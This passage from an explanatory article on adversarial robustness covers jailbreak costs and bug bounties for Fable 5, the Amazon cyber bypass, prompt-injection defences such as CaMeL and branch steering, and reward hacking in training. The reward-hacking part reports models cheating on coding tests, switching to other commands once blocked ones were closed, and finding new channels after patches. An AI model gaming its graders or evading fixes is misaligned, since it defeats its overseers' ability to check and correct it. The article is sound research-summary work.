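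The price also applies only to fixed attacks. The team left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses because running them across so many requests would have been too expensive. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues say it costs substantially more than fixed attacks. But an attacker who uses the model's responses to guide the search could spend more on each candidate attack and still pay less overall, for the same reasons that adaptive attacks were so effective against academic defences.

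Errors in scoring probably didn't create the gap between the models. Three automated judges had to agree before an answer counted as a success. When people checked 600 answers, they found that the judges had counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes. A jailbreak that really works on 90% of requests would therefore score about 69%, below the 75% threshold, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. People also checked 100 answers from each of two earlier versions of the stronger models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and after a second review found no successes that the judges could have missed.

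$14,200 is a serious obstacle for a bored teenager, but a government could easily afford it, and so could a criminal group that expects to make millions from a cyberattack. The announcement describes the leaderboard as "a floor, not a clean bill of health", which seems right.

### Bug bounties and the first bypass of Fable 5

Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran a bug bounty, which pays outside researchers for the weaknesses they report. It produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing. Another outside partner sent the model single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 public jailbreak techniques, and the model complied with none of them. However, Anthropic reports that UK AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief period of testing. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*,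 the company's own staff, the US government and other organisations spent a total of thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release.

Three days after Fable 5's release, the US government banned foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't tell who was a foreign national, so it shut off access for everyone. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes the restrictions to a cybersecurity jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them.

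In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic says that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, and the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. However, the new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

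The bounty's reported result concerned universal jailbreaks, so the Amazon technique, which was narrow, does not mean the bounty failed. Anthropic distinguishes three kinds of jailbreak. A minor one gets the model to do something that the classifiers block only as a precaution, a narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company counts every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 up to the end of June as minor. Finding no universal jailbreaks reveals very little about how many of the other two kinds exist.

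Other people also claimed to have broken Fable 5. 0DIN, which runs a bug bounty for AI systems, says it had 11 jailbreaks for the model before the famous one became public. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic had investigated one researcher's claim and found that some of the examples hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information from public sources. Both 0DIN and Anthropic have a commercial interest in how these claims are counted, and the number of jailbreaks means little unless we know what each one unlocked.

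A thousand hours is also a small amount of searching for a widely used model. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 1,000 of them each spent an hour looking for a jailbreak, they would match the whole bounty. Most would be less skilled than the bounty hunters, but they would go on for as long as the model was available. Anthropic thinks somebody will probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. It aims to make the search so slow and costly that it can notice and stop the attacker before the jailbreak is widely used.

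### Prompt injection in developers' own tests

The companies also test whether planted text can redirect their models when the models work as agents. Anthropic reports in its system card, the safety report that accompanies a model, that Mythos 5 got the best result so far on a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. It rates the model's general agent safety as broadly comparable to that of its predecessors.

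*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, gives a less favourable account of the same card. It concludes that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that a reassuring headline obscured this. Both accounts can be true, since a model can improve on one benchmark and get worse on other tests, but a reader who saw only the record score would get the wrong impression.

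A benchmark score is also hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker made. When Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 4 Argon, slightly more than twice as many queries produced 2.6 times as many successes, and the results showed no sign that the attacker was near its limit.

### Are the answers any good?

A jailbreak may produce an answer that looks dangerous but is useless. The model may get the details wrong, or the jailbreak may distort the request so much that the answer no longer addresses the original question. If this happens often, counts of successful jailbreaks exaggerate the danger.

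Timm and colleagues guarded against part of this problem by requiring an answer to be relevant, give actionable help, and contain at least half of the harmful elements listed for that request. But they did not check whether the answers were correct. The team cites work by Nikolić and colleagues showing that jailbreaks can make a model less capable, which they called the "jailbreak tax". It also cites a newer finding by Zhu and colleagues that the tax disappears as models become more capable.

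UK AISI's universal jailbreaks extracted forbidden information with accuracy close to that of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The institute adds that a high compliance rate may not indicate much risk, because it doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers.

An accurate answer can also be harmless if the attacker could have got it elsewhere. Anthropic made this its main defence in the Amazon case and has since built it into a draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks. It proposes to score each jailbreak on how far it takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. A jailbreak that scores zero on the first criterion gets the lowest rating regardless of the other three.

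The company illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every security scanner can detect Log4Shell.

That seems sensible for a company deciding which reports to deal with first. But existing tools include other AI models, so a jailbreak of Fable 5 can count as less severe because a competitor has weak safeguards. Each company could then play down its own jailbreaks by pointing to the others' models, while attackers used whichever model was easiest to break. Even a narrow, harmless bypass shows that the classifiers have a gap, and the next person to search near it may find something worse.

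### Where light testing misled

The lightest test in these experiments was to send harmful requests without any jailbreak. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol each answered 1 request in 360. Attacks then produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The choice of requests could have misled a tester even more. Half of the 360 requests stated their harmful purpose fairly openly, and the other half were technical questions whose harm lay in the content. None of the four models answered any of the 180 openly harmful requests, even with ten tries each. A tester who used only those would have given a perfect score even to Grok 4.5, the easiest of the four to break.

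A thousand random combinations predicted the expert's results far better than plain requests did, because they were a weaker version of the same attack. Plain requests mostly measure whether a model recognises undisguised harm, which all four could do. The random combinations put Grok and Gemini in the right order, separated both from the two stronger models, and showed in which domains the expert would do best. Even so, the random search badly understated what the expert would achieve. In that search, 1.8% of combinations were universal against Gemini, and nobody could have known from that figure that the expert would reach 46%.

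Test results in one domain were poor predictors of results in another. Biology gets the most attention from companies and outside testers and has the strongest safeguards, so a company that reports only its biology results may be describing its best case.

So far, the low-effort tests and most of the high-effort ones have not produced a universal jailbreak of the strongest models. This result applies only to the dangerous subjects that the classifiers guard. Franco's adaptive attack, which covered a much wider range of harms, got some harmful answers from Anthropic's models, including Fable 5. Tests that never find a jailbreak also can't show whether a new version is any better than the last. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the newest version in November, again with strong cyber and biology safeguards on the public model. To find out whether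 those safeguards are stronger than Fable 5's, a tester would need an attack that could break at least one of them.

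## What happens when the optimiser is a training process and not an attacker?

Training can put heavy pressure on a system's flaws without anyone attacking it. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes many answers, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests, another language model with a marking scheme, or a reward model, which is a network trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer.

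All of these graders make mistakes. When a bad answer gets a high score, training makes similar answers more likely, because it relies only on the score. Much as KataGo did, the grader stays fixed while a learning program makes a huge number of attempts and gets a score for each one. The program can exploit the grader's mistakes without intending to cheat. Researchers call the result reward hacking, or over-optimisation when the grader is a reward model.

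### A true score that rises and then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) were the first to measure this effect systematically. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's labels for 100,000 pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

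The experiments used two optimisation methods. Best-of-n selection draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

To measure how far the optimisation had gone, the team used the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimised model $P$ and the starting model $Q$,

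$$D = \sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

This is zero if the two models give every answer $x$ with the same probability, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that the starting model rarely gave. With $d=\sqrt{D}$, the gold scores closely fitted

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how fast the gold score improves at first, and $\beta$ is how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaks.

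The divergence of best-of-n has a simple formula:

$$D = \log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With 10 answers this is 2.30 − 0.90 = 1.40, so $d$ is 1.18. With 1,000 answers it is 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91, so $d$ is 2.43. A hundred times as many answers therefore only doubles $d$. (Strictly, the formula gives an upper limit, as *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves. It is nearly exact if the model hardly ever gives the same answer twice.)

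The next table uses made-up constants, $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, to show the shape of the curve.

| Answers drawn | Divergence | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.02 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

A tester who stopped at 150 answers would see only improvement. At 1,000 the decline is still small enough to miss, but by 60,000 a third of the gain is lost. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

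Larger proxies gave higher peaks and slower declines. More training data for the proxy also helped, but the team found no clean law for this effect, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) attempts to find one. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from the optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. The team compared only these two sizes.

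Developers often penalise the model for diverging from its starting point. In these experiments, the penalty improved the gold score no more than stopping training early would have.

### Why the tails of the errors matter

Gao and colleagues measured a decline but could not say in general when one must happen. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that a lot depends on how common very large errors are. They treat the grader's score as the true value $V$ plus an error $X$. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of a very large one shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

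$$\lim_{x\to\infty} e^{tx}\Pr(X>x)=\infty \quad\text{for every } t>0.$$

Otherwise it is light-tailed. People's heights have light tails, and financial returns have heavy ones.

Two graders score answers whose true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each grader's error is independent of the true value. The first grader's errors follow the same bell curve, while the second grader's errors exceed any size $x$ above 1 with probability $1/x^2$. If a developer keeps only answers that score above some threshold, the average true value of the kept answers is as follows.

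| Score threshold | Light-tailed errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.8 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.02 |

With light tails, the most likely way to score 10 is to get about 5 from value and 5 from error, because two fairly large numbers are much more likely than one very large one. Half of any further increase in the score therefore comes from value. If the errors had twice the standard deviation, only a fifth would come from value, but the true value would still rise with the score.

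When errors are heavy-tailed, one above 10 occurs once in 100 answers, while a true value above 10 occurs about once in $10^{23}$. Nearly every answer that scores above 10 is therefore an ordinary answer with a large error. Mild selection for high scores still helps, but strong selection yields answers that are no better on average than unselected ones.

A penalty on divergence doesn't solve this. The second grader gives an error above a million to one answer in a trillion. A model that produced such answers once in every 100,000 would raise its average score by at least 10 points, but its divergence from the starting model would be only about 0.00015. The penalty would hardly increase, and the answers would be no better than before. Kwa and colleagues prove that such a model exists whenever the scores are heavy-tailed, though training may not find it.

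Best-of-n is less exposed because it can't select a one-in-a-trillion answer it never draws. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-n avoids the severe form of the problem for some heavy tails, though the proof doesn't cover tails as heavy as $1/x^2$. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) finds that heavy tails can be harmless for problems with a checkable answer, as long as correct answers dominate among the very highest scores.

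### What real reward models look like

Kwa and colleagues measured the scores that two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, assigned to text. Most of the score distributions looked close to a bell curve, including the most realistic one, which came from 16,000 texts written by a chat model. One test on random text was ambiguous. A directed search for high-scoring text found nothing extreme enough to matter, although it covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

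The guarantee for light-tailed errors also requires that the errors be independent of the true value and that the true value have no upper limit. Independence probably fails in practice, because otherwise the gold score in Gao and colleagues' experiments should have kept rising.

Kwa and colleagues give an example of how this can go wrong. Suppose the grader makes errors only on mediocre answers, those within one standard deviation of the average, and judges all the others perfectly. If those errors have a standard deviation of 2, the very highest scores come almost entirely from mediocre answers, even though the errors have light tails and average out to zero. (They give the average value in the limit as 0. By my own working of their example it is 1, but either way it stops growing.)

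Gao and colleagues suggest a more familiar cause. Longer answers may always have been better in the proxy's training data, so the proxy learns to reward length. The proxy is accurate on ordinary answers, but optimisation leads the model to produce answers much longer than any the proxy was trained on, where extra length no longer helps.

### When the grader can only pass or fail an answer

Many recent models train on maths and coding problems, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. This limits how large a scoring error can be, so what matters is which wrong answers the program accepts and whether training can find them.

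In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty graders. Random errors slowed the training but hardly changed the final result, even when the grader accepted 20% of wrong answers. Consistent errors were much worse. When the grader accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", the model learned to include the word and stopped improving. When the word was "python", the model began writing imitation code with an arbitrary number as its output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero.

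The difference arose because answers that began with "Certainly" usually contained sound reasoning, while those with "python" usually didn't. It also depended on how often the model already used the word, and rare words that went with bad answers tended to disappear before training could exploit them.

The grader's initial error rate was a poor guide to how training would turn out. One grader accepted answers within a certain distance above or below the correct one. Another accepted such answers on only one side, so it made strictly fewer errors. Training against it still ended worse, because the model could learn to err consistently in that direction.

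Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, isolated another condition: whether the same wrong answer is accepted on many problems. They trained a tiny network on 64 multiplication problems, with a grader that accepted the correct answer and exactly one wrong answer to each. In some runs the accepted wrong answer was the same for every problem, and in others few problems shared one. Before training, about 13% of the accepted answers were wrong. After training, the share was 2.5% when each wrong answer worked on only one problem and 16% when the same one worked on all of them.

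This happens because the network uses the same weights for every problem. Training on a problem that accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all problems, and training on one that rejects it makes it less likely. When Li and colleagues gave each problem its own separate weights, the effect disappeared. The rise from 13% to 16% was within the margin of error, but with a higher learning rate the share rose by 60 percentage points. A fault that works on many problems is the counterpart of a universal jailbreak, and it seems to be the kind that training amplifies.

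That may explain a reassuring result in Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026). Zhang trained small coding models on 250 tasks from a widely used collection, whose tests accept some wrong programs because each task has only about three. Other copies trained on the same tasks with about a hundred tests each. After 400 steps, the two groups differed by only 0.2 percentage points on new tasks. The weak tests did reward wrong programs, but no more often at the end of training than at the start, even when training was twice as long. The models had made the same mistakes before training. The mistakes also seem to have been specific to each task, so by Li and colleagues' account there was no general trick to learn. But the models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and Zhang makes no claim about larger ones.

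### Does longer training make grader faults matter more?

Training can exploit a grader's flaws if the grader is weak enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions. A language model graded the answers against a list of criteria, and three stronger models checked its grading. At each stage, the study counted the criteria that the training grader newly marked as met but all three checkers rejected.

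| Training grader | Subject | Newly credited criteria that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Medicine | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | Science | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak grader wrongly gave credit in only about 10% of its judgements of the untrained model's medical answers. A separate medical benchmark showed the same rise and fall that Gao and colleagues had found. When the model was trained with the weak grader, its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. When it was trained with the strong grader, its score was still improving at the end.

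A better grader didn't fix the flaws in the lists of criteria. Judges who used the lists preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original model, partly because the trained model's answers were less accurate and less concise. The lists mostly rewarded answers for including things, so training produced answers that included more.

Training can also leave a flaw unexploited. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a grader. Models learned to exploit its biases towards certain words and self-praise, but not two others, probably because the models rarely produced the behaviour those two rewarded. Frequency isn't the only factor, though. In the coding experiments of *SimHack* (2026), models that cheated more at the start didn't always reach a 50% cheating rate sooner.

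Comparisons of finished models also suggest that reinforcement learning increases cheating. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of open models from before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. The later model in each pair exploited flaws in its tasks 32% to 170% more often, with the largest increases in coding. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) found exploits in 0.6% of runs by DeepSeek-V3 and 13.9% of runs by R1-Zero, which started from the same base model but relied mainly on reinforcement learning. The two models' training also differed in other ways, so reinforcement learning may not explain the whole gap.

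### Do stronger models exploit graders more?

The evidence conflicts on whether more capable models exploit flawed graders more. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), which gives models coding tasks that they can pass only by cheating, more capable models generally cheated more. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, though newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. *SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend. Strong and weak models did about equally well on the tests they could see, but the strong ones did much better on hidden tests. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that, among models that answer questions about images, larger ones exploited the grader less, though models with 32 billion parameters still did so. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters all came to exploit the weak grader by about the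 same amount.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against inferring a general effect of size from comparisons between different companies' models, which also differ in training and prompting. The tasks differ too. Stronger models are better at finding loopholes but also at solving problems honestly, which *ImpossibleBench* makes impossible. Thaman's results fit this explanation, since some models that almost never cheated on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. If that is right, stronger models will cheat less on any given task, but developers will also give them harder tasks.

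### How far is a training process like an attacker?

Training has most of an attacker's advantages. It makes many attempts, as in repeated jailbreaking, and uses a score to direct the search. It can also reuse what it finds, because a trick that works once changes the weights and so affects later answers to other questions. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless example. OpenAI built a reward model to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality, and it happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. Models trained with it mentioned these creatures more often. OpenAI then used those models' answers to train further models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins.

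An attacker wants the system to fail, while training favours whatever earns a high score most easily. If honest work is easier than cheating, training will reinforce honest work and may never exploit the flaw. Ordinary training also acts only on answers the model produces, so it can't exploit a blind spot in the grader until the model happens to produce an answer that triggers it. An attacker who suspects the blind spot can test it directly, however strange the required answer. A grader that holds up during training may therefore still fail against a person who tries to fool it.

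The developer also has far more control over training than over an attacker. They can read every attempt, stop early, or check progress with a second grader that the training never uses. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect grader at one training step in ten prevented most of the damage from a fault that only stalled progress. When the fault caused a collapse, they needed the perfect grader at every second step. Fixing the loopholes also helps. In Thaman's tests, simple changes to the environment cut exploits by 88%.

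These differences shrink as models become able to look for loopholes deliberately, because they no longer have to find them by chance and each repair gives them a reason to search for another. Gao and colleagues didn't expect their 2022 models to be capable of manipulating the proxy on purpose, and warned that their formulas might stop holding once models could. Thaman found that 72% of exploits came with explicit reasoning justifying them, often as legitimate problem-solving. Rogero reports that when a team at Qwen blocked GitHub commands that agents were using to cheat, the agents tried others. OpenAI's models exploited an internal software system for over two months during training. Within days of the company patching the faults they had used, the models had found another way to communicate through the same system.

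## When does a flaw stay small?

A flaw stays small when something limits the damage that even the best attacker can do. For example, the rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early removed the losing move altogether. Few flaws are that easy to remove. Other possible limits range from mathematical proofs to banning attackers' accounts, and some are much more reliable than others.

### A computed worst case

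In some games, a computer can calculate exactly how much a strategy would lose to a perfect opponent. Game theorists call this its exploitability. If $u(\sigma,\tau)$ is what strategy $\sigma$ wins on average against opponent $\tau$, and $v$ is what perfect play is sure of winning, then

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma) = v - \min_{\tau} u(\sigma,\tau).$$

The minimum covers every possible opponent, including those nobody has built, so if exploitability is zero, an adversary has no flaw to find.

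A match between two programs may reveal little about how exploitable either one is. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock loses every game to one that always plays paper, so it is as exploitable as possible. A program that chooses at random can't be exploited at all. Yet the two break even on average against each other, so a long match between them would suggest that they were equally good.

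The poker program Cepheus loses very little even to a perfect opponent. Bowling, Burch and colleagues first presented it in 2015. It plays two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes, a game with about $3 \times 10^{14}$ decision points. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (2017), they calculate that a perfect opponent would win an average of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind (a forced opening bet) per hand from it. Someone who played perfectly against Cepheus for 12 hours a day for 70 years would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

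Cepheus learned by self-play, as KataGo did. But each of its 1,579 rounds of learning covered the entire game, so it also practised situations that good players rarely reach. This took 900 processor-years. Nobody could do the same for Go, which has vastly more positions.

The team also compared Cepheus with older programs. Losses are in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Program | Loss to Cepheus | Loss to a perfect opponent |
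|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |
| Cepheus | 0 | 0.986 |

Hyperborean 2009 did slightly better than the 2008 version against Cepheus but was far more exploitable. Cepheus plays almost perfectly, but it doesn't target its opponent's particular mistakes, much as the random player doesn't punish the one that always plays rock. Luck also hides small differences. Even after 100,000 hands, the margin of error is about 31 thousandths of a big blind per hand, which is larger than any of the losses to Cepheus in the table.

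### Strong poker programs with large flaws

When poker players can bet any number of chips, the game has over $10^{160}$ decision points, and nobody can calculate a perfect reply to a strategy. Programs of the mid-2010s instead solved a simplified version that treated similar hands as identical and allowed only a few bet sizes. In the 2016 computer poker championship, the matches between the top three programs were all decided by less than 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

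Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, tested the second- and third-placed programs and two older ones with a fairly crude attack. The attack tracks the probability that the program holds each of the 1,326 possible hands, based on what the program would have done with each one. It then chooses the action with the best expected result, assuming that nobody bets again. Because the attack follows the rules of poker, a perfect opponent would win at least as much.

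Every program lost more than 3.18 big blinds per hand, whereas folding every hand immediately would have lost only 0.75. The third-placed program, Act1, had lost to the second-placed Slumbot in the championship but lost less to the attack. Most of the losses came from the programs treating different hands as identical, a flaw their usual opponents hadn't exploited.

The attack could look up what its opponent would do with every hand, which a person at a poker table can't do. The results therefore show how large the flaws were, but not how much a human could have won.

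The same attack can also miss a flaw. Lisý and Bowling tried it on a program that distinguished every hand but considered only a few bet sizes. When the attack used only those bet sizes, it lost 536 thousandths of a big blind per hand, although a perfect opponent with the same restriction would have won 90. When it could use 56 bet sizes, it won 2,403 thousandths per hand. A failed attack therefore doesn't put an upper limit on a flaw the way a calculated worst case can.

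### Guarantees for image classifiers

Nobody can calculate a worst case over every possible image, but it is possible to guarantee that small changes to a particular image won't alter a classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, do this by having a classifier label many noisy copies of the image and taking the most common label. Suppose that label has a probability $p$ of more than one half, and the noise has width $\sigma$. Then no change smaller than

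$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations that a bell-curve variable stays below with probability $p$. If 99% of the noisy copies get the same label, it is 2.33, so noise of width 0.5 gives a guaranteed radius of about 1.16.

This is essentially the formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error. Here a single nearby error doesn't matter, because the other noisy copies outvote it. An attacker has to move the image far enough that the label loses its majority. Even in the worst case, where all the errors lie behind a flat boundary and the attacker moves the image straight towards it, the image has to move by $R$.

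Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so testers estimate it by sampling, and the guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that the sampling typically takes 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per image. *RRISE* (2026) puts the total for 50,000 ImageNet photographs at over 1,500 GPU-hours.

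Sampling also limits the radius. If all 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, a tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p$ is above 99.93%, which gives a radius of 3.2 noise widths. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises only to 3.8.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the system labels correctly, with a label guaranteed not to change under any perturbation within a given radius. The next table compares the ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues with those in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues, 2025), where another network removes most of the noise before classification.

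| Guaranteed radius | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 74% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 64% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 40% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 29% |

The 2025 figures come from only 100 images, so the 74% is not clearly better than the 71% that Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues reported in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022).

These radii are small. A change of size 1 could alter one pixel by the full 255 levels of brightness, or a thousand pixels by 8 levels each. People can hardly see a change of size 5, so an attack could exceed even the largest radius in the table without anyone noticing.

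A larger radius usually requires more noise, which makes the classifier less accurate on ordinary images. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) started with a classifier that was normally 88.6% accurate. The best of the methods they compared reached 70% accuracy with noise of width 1 and 48% with noise of width 2.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate guarantees that small changes to an input won't change the classifier's answer, but that answer may already be wrong. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that a classifier that gives every image the same label would receive a certificate for all of them. An image that an attacker has already altered can also receive one, which would then guarantee that small changes won't correct the wrong answer.

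The guarantee also covers only the kind of change that its radius measures. Rotating an image slightly can alter many pixels, so the rotated image may fall far outside the radius even though a person sees the same object. The guarantee also doesn't protect against a backdoor, a hidden weakness that someone plants during training. Cullen and colleagues add that an attacker who can read the certificates learns where not to search. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead users to neglect other protections.

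That is a good reason to describe certificates carefully, but they are still useful. Within the radius, extra computing power doesn't help the attacker, and testing against known attacks can't show that.

Certificates are harder to apply to language models because the distance between two texts is a poor measure of how differently a model should treat them. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting the success rate of gradient-based attacks on Llama 3 from 84.2% to 1.2%, with a guarantee that covers a limited number of edits to the input. An attacker who rephrases a whole request without changing its meaning would usually be outside that guarantee.

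### Limits on what an agent can do

A developer can also accept that an attacker may fool the model, and limit what the model can do if that happens. CaMeL, the plan-then-execute defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes six designs based on this idea. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's appointments to their boss. The agent first commits to reading the calendar and sending one email to that address. An attacker who has planted text in a calendar entry can't make the agent take any other kind of action, but can still change what the email says. In another design, separate agents each process part of the untrusted material. An attacker could take over any of these agents, so the developer must make sure none of them can do anything harmful.

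The loss in performance depends on how much of the task the agent can plan in advance. On AgentDojo, CaMeL lowered performance by only seven percentage points. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the idea of fixing the plan in advance to agents that operate a computer through its screen, where the right next step often depends on what appears. With five attempts at each task, the larger commercial models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Some smaller open models did up to 19% better with the fixed plan.

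The plans for these agents need branches, such as clicking one button if a page shows an error and another if it doesn't. An attacker can choose the branch by showing a false error on a malicious page. The study calls this branch steering, and the study's extra defences didn't fully prevent it. The attacker can still do only what some branch of the plan allows, but a plan with enough branches for complicated work may allow quite a lot.

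Another approach is to track which information came from untrusted sources and ask a person before that information influences an important action. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents with this kind of tracking completed as many tasks as an agent without it, while asking for approval 1.5 to 2.6 times less often. No attack succeeded, but the study assumed that a person would notice and stop any harmful action. Real users may approve requests without reading them. Asking less often should help, though the study didn't measure how carefully people check.

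These limits work whether or not the system recognises an attack, so a more persuasive attack is no better at getting past them. But they only work if the developer can list the permitted actions, which is much easier for an agent that sends emails than for a chatbot whose harmful output is advice.

### Bans and query limits

An attacker may also run out of tries. Suppose each try has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, independently of the others, and a company bans an account after 50 failed tries. One account then gives the attacker only a 0.5% chance, but the attacker can open more accounts.

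| Accounts | Total tries | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 99% |

If accounts were banned after 5 tries instead of 50, the attacker would need ten times as many for the same chance of success. The protection therefore depends heavily on the price of an account. Under the 50-try rule, a success takes 200 accounts on average, which would cost $200 at $1 each, or $20,000 if identity checks raised the price to $100.

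A ban is less useful against an attacker who learns from each try, because the attacker can use what they learned on the next account. It may also come too late, since many of Nasr and colleagues' successful attacks would have finished before a 50-try limit took effect. Attackers can also practise on another system, or on a downloaded model that nobody monitors.

Stricter limits affect honest users too. If a classifier wrongly triggers in 5% of an honest user's sessions, a limit of 50 triggers would get that user banned after about a thousand sessions. A company could give more weight to several triggers close together, but a patient attacker could then spread the attempts out.

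There is little direct evidence of how well bans work. Most published attack experiments measure queries, dollars or hours, not how many accounts a real attacker would have lost.

### When layers multiply

If an attack has to get past two safeguards, its chance of success is

$$P(\text{passes both}) = P(\text{passes the first}) \times P(\text{passes the second, given that it passed the first}).$$

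Suppose each of two safeguards misses 1% of attacks. If half the attacks that pass the first also pass the second, the pair misses 1 in 200, compared with 1 in 10,000 if the safeguards failed independently.

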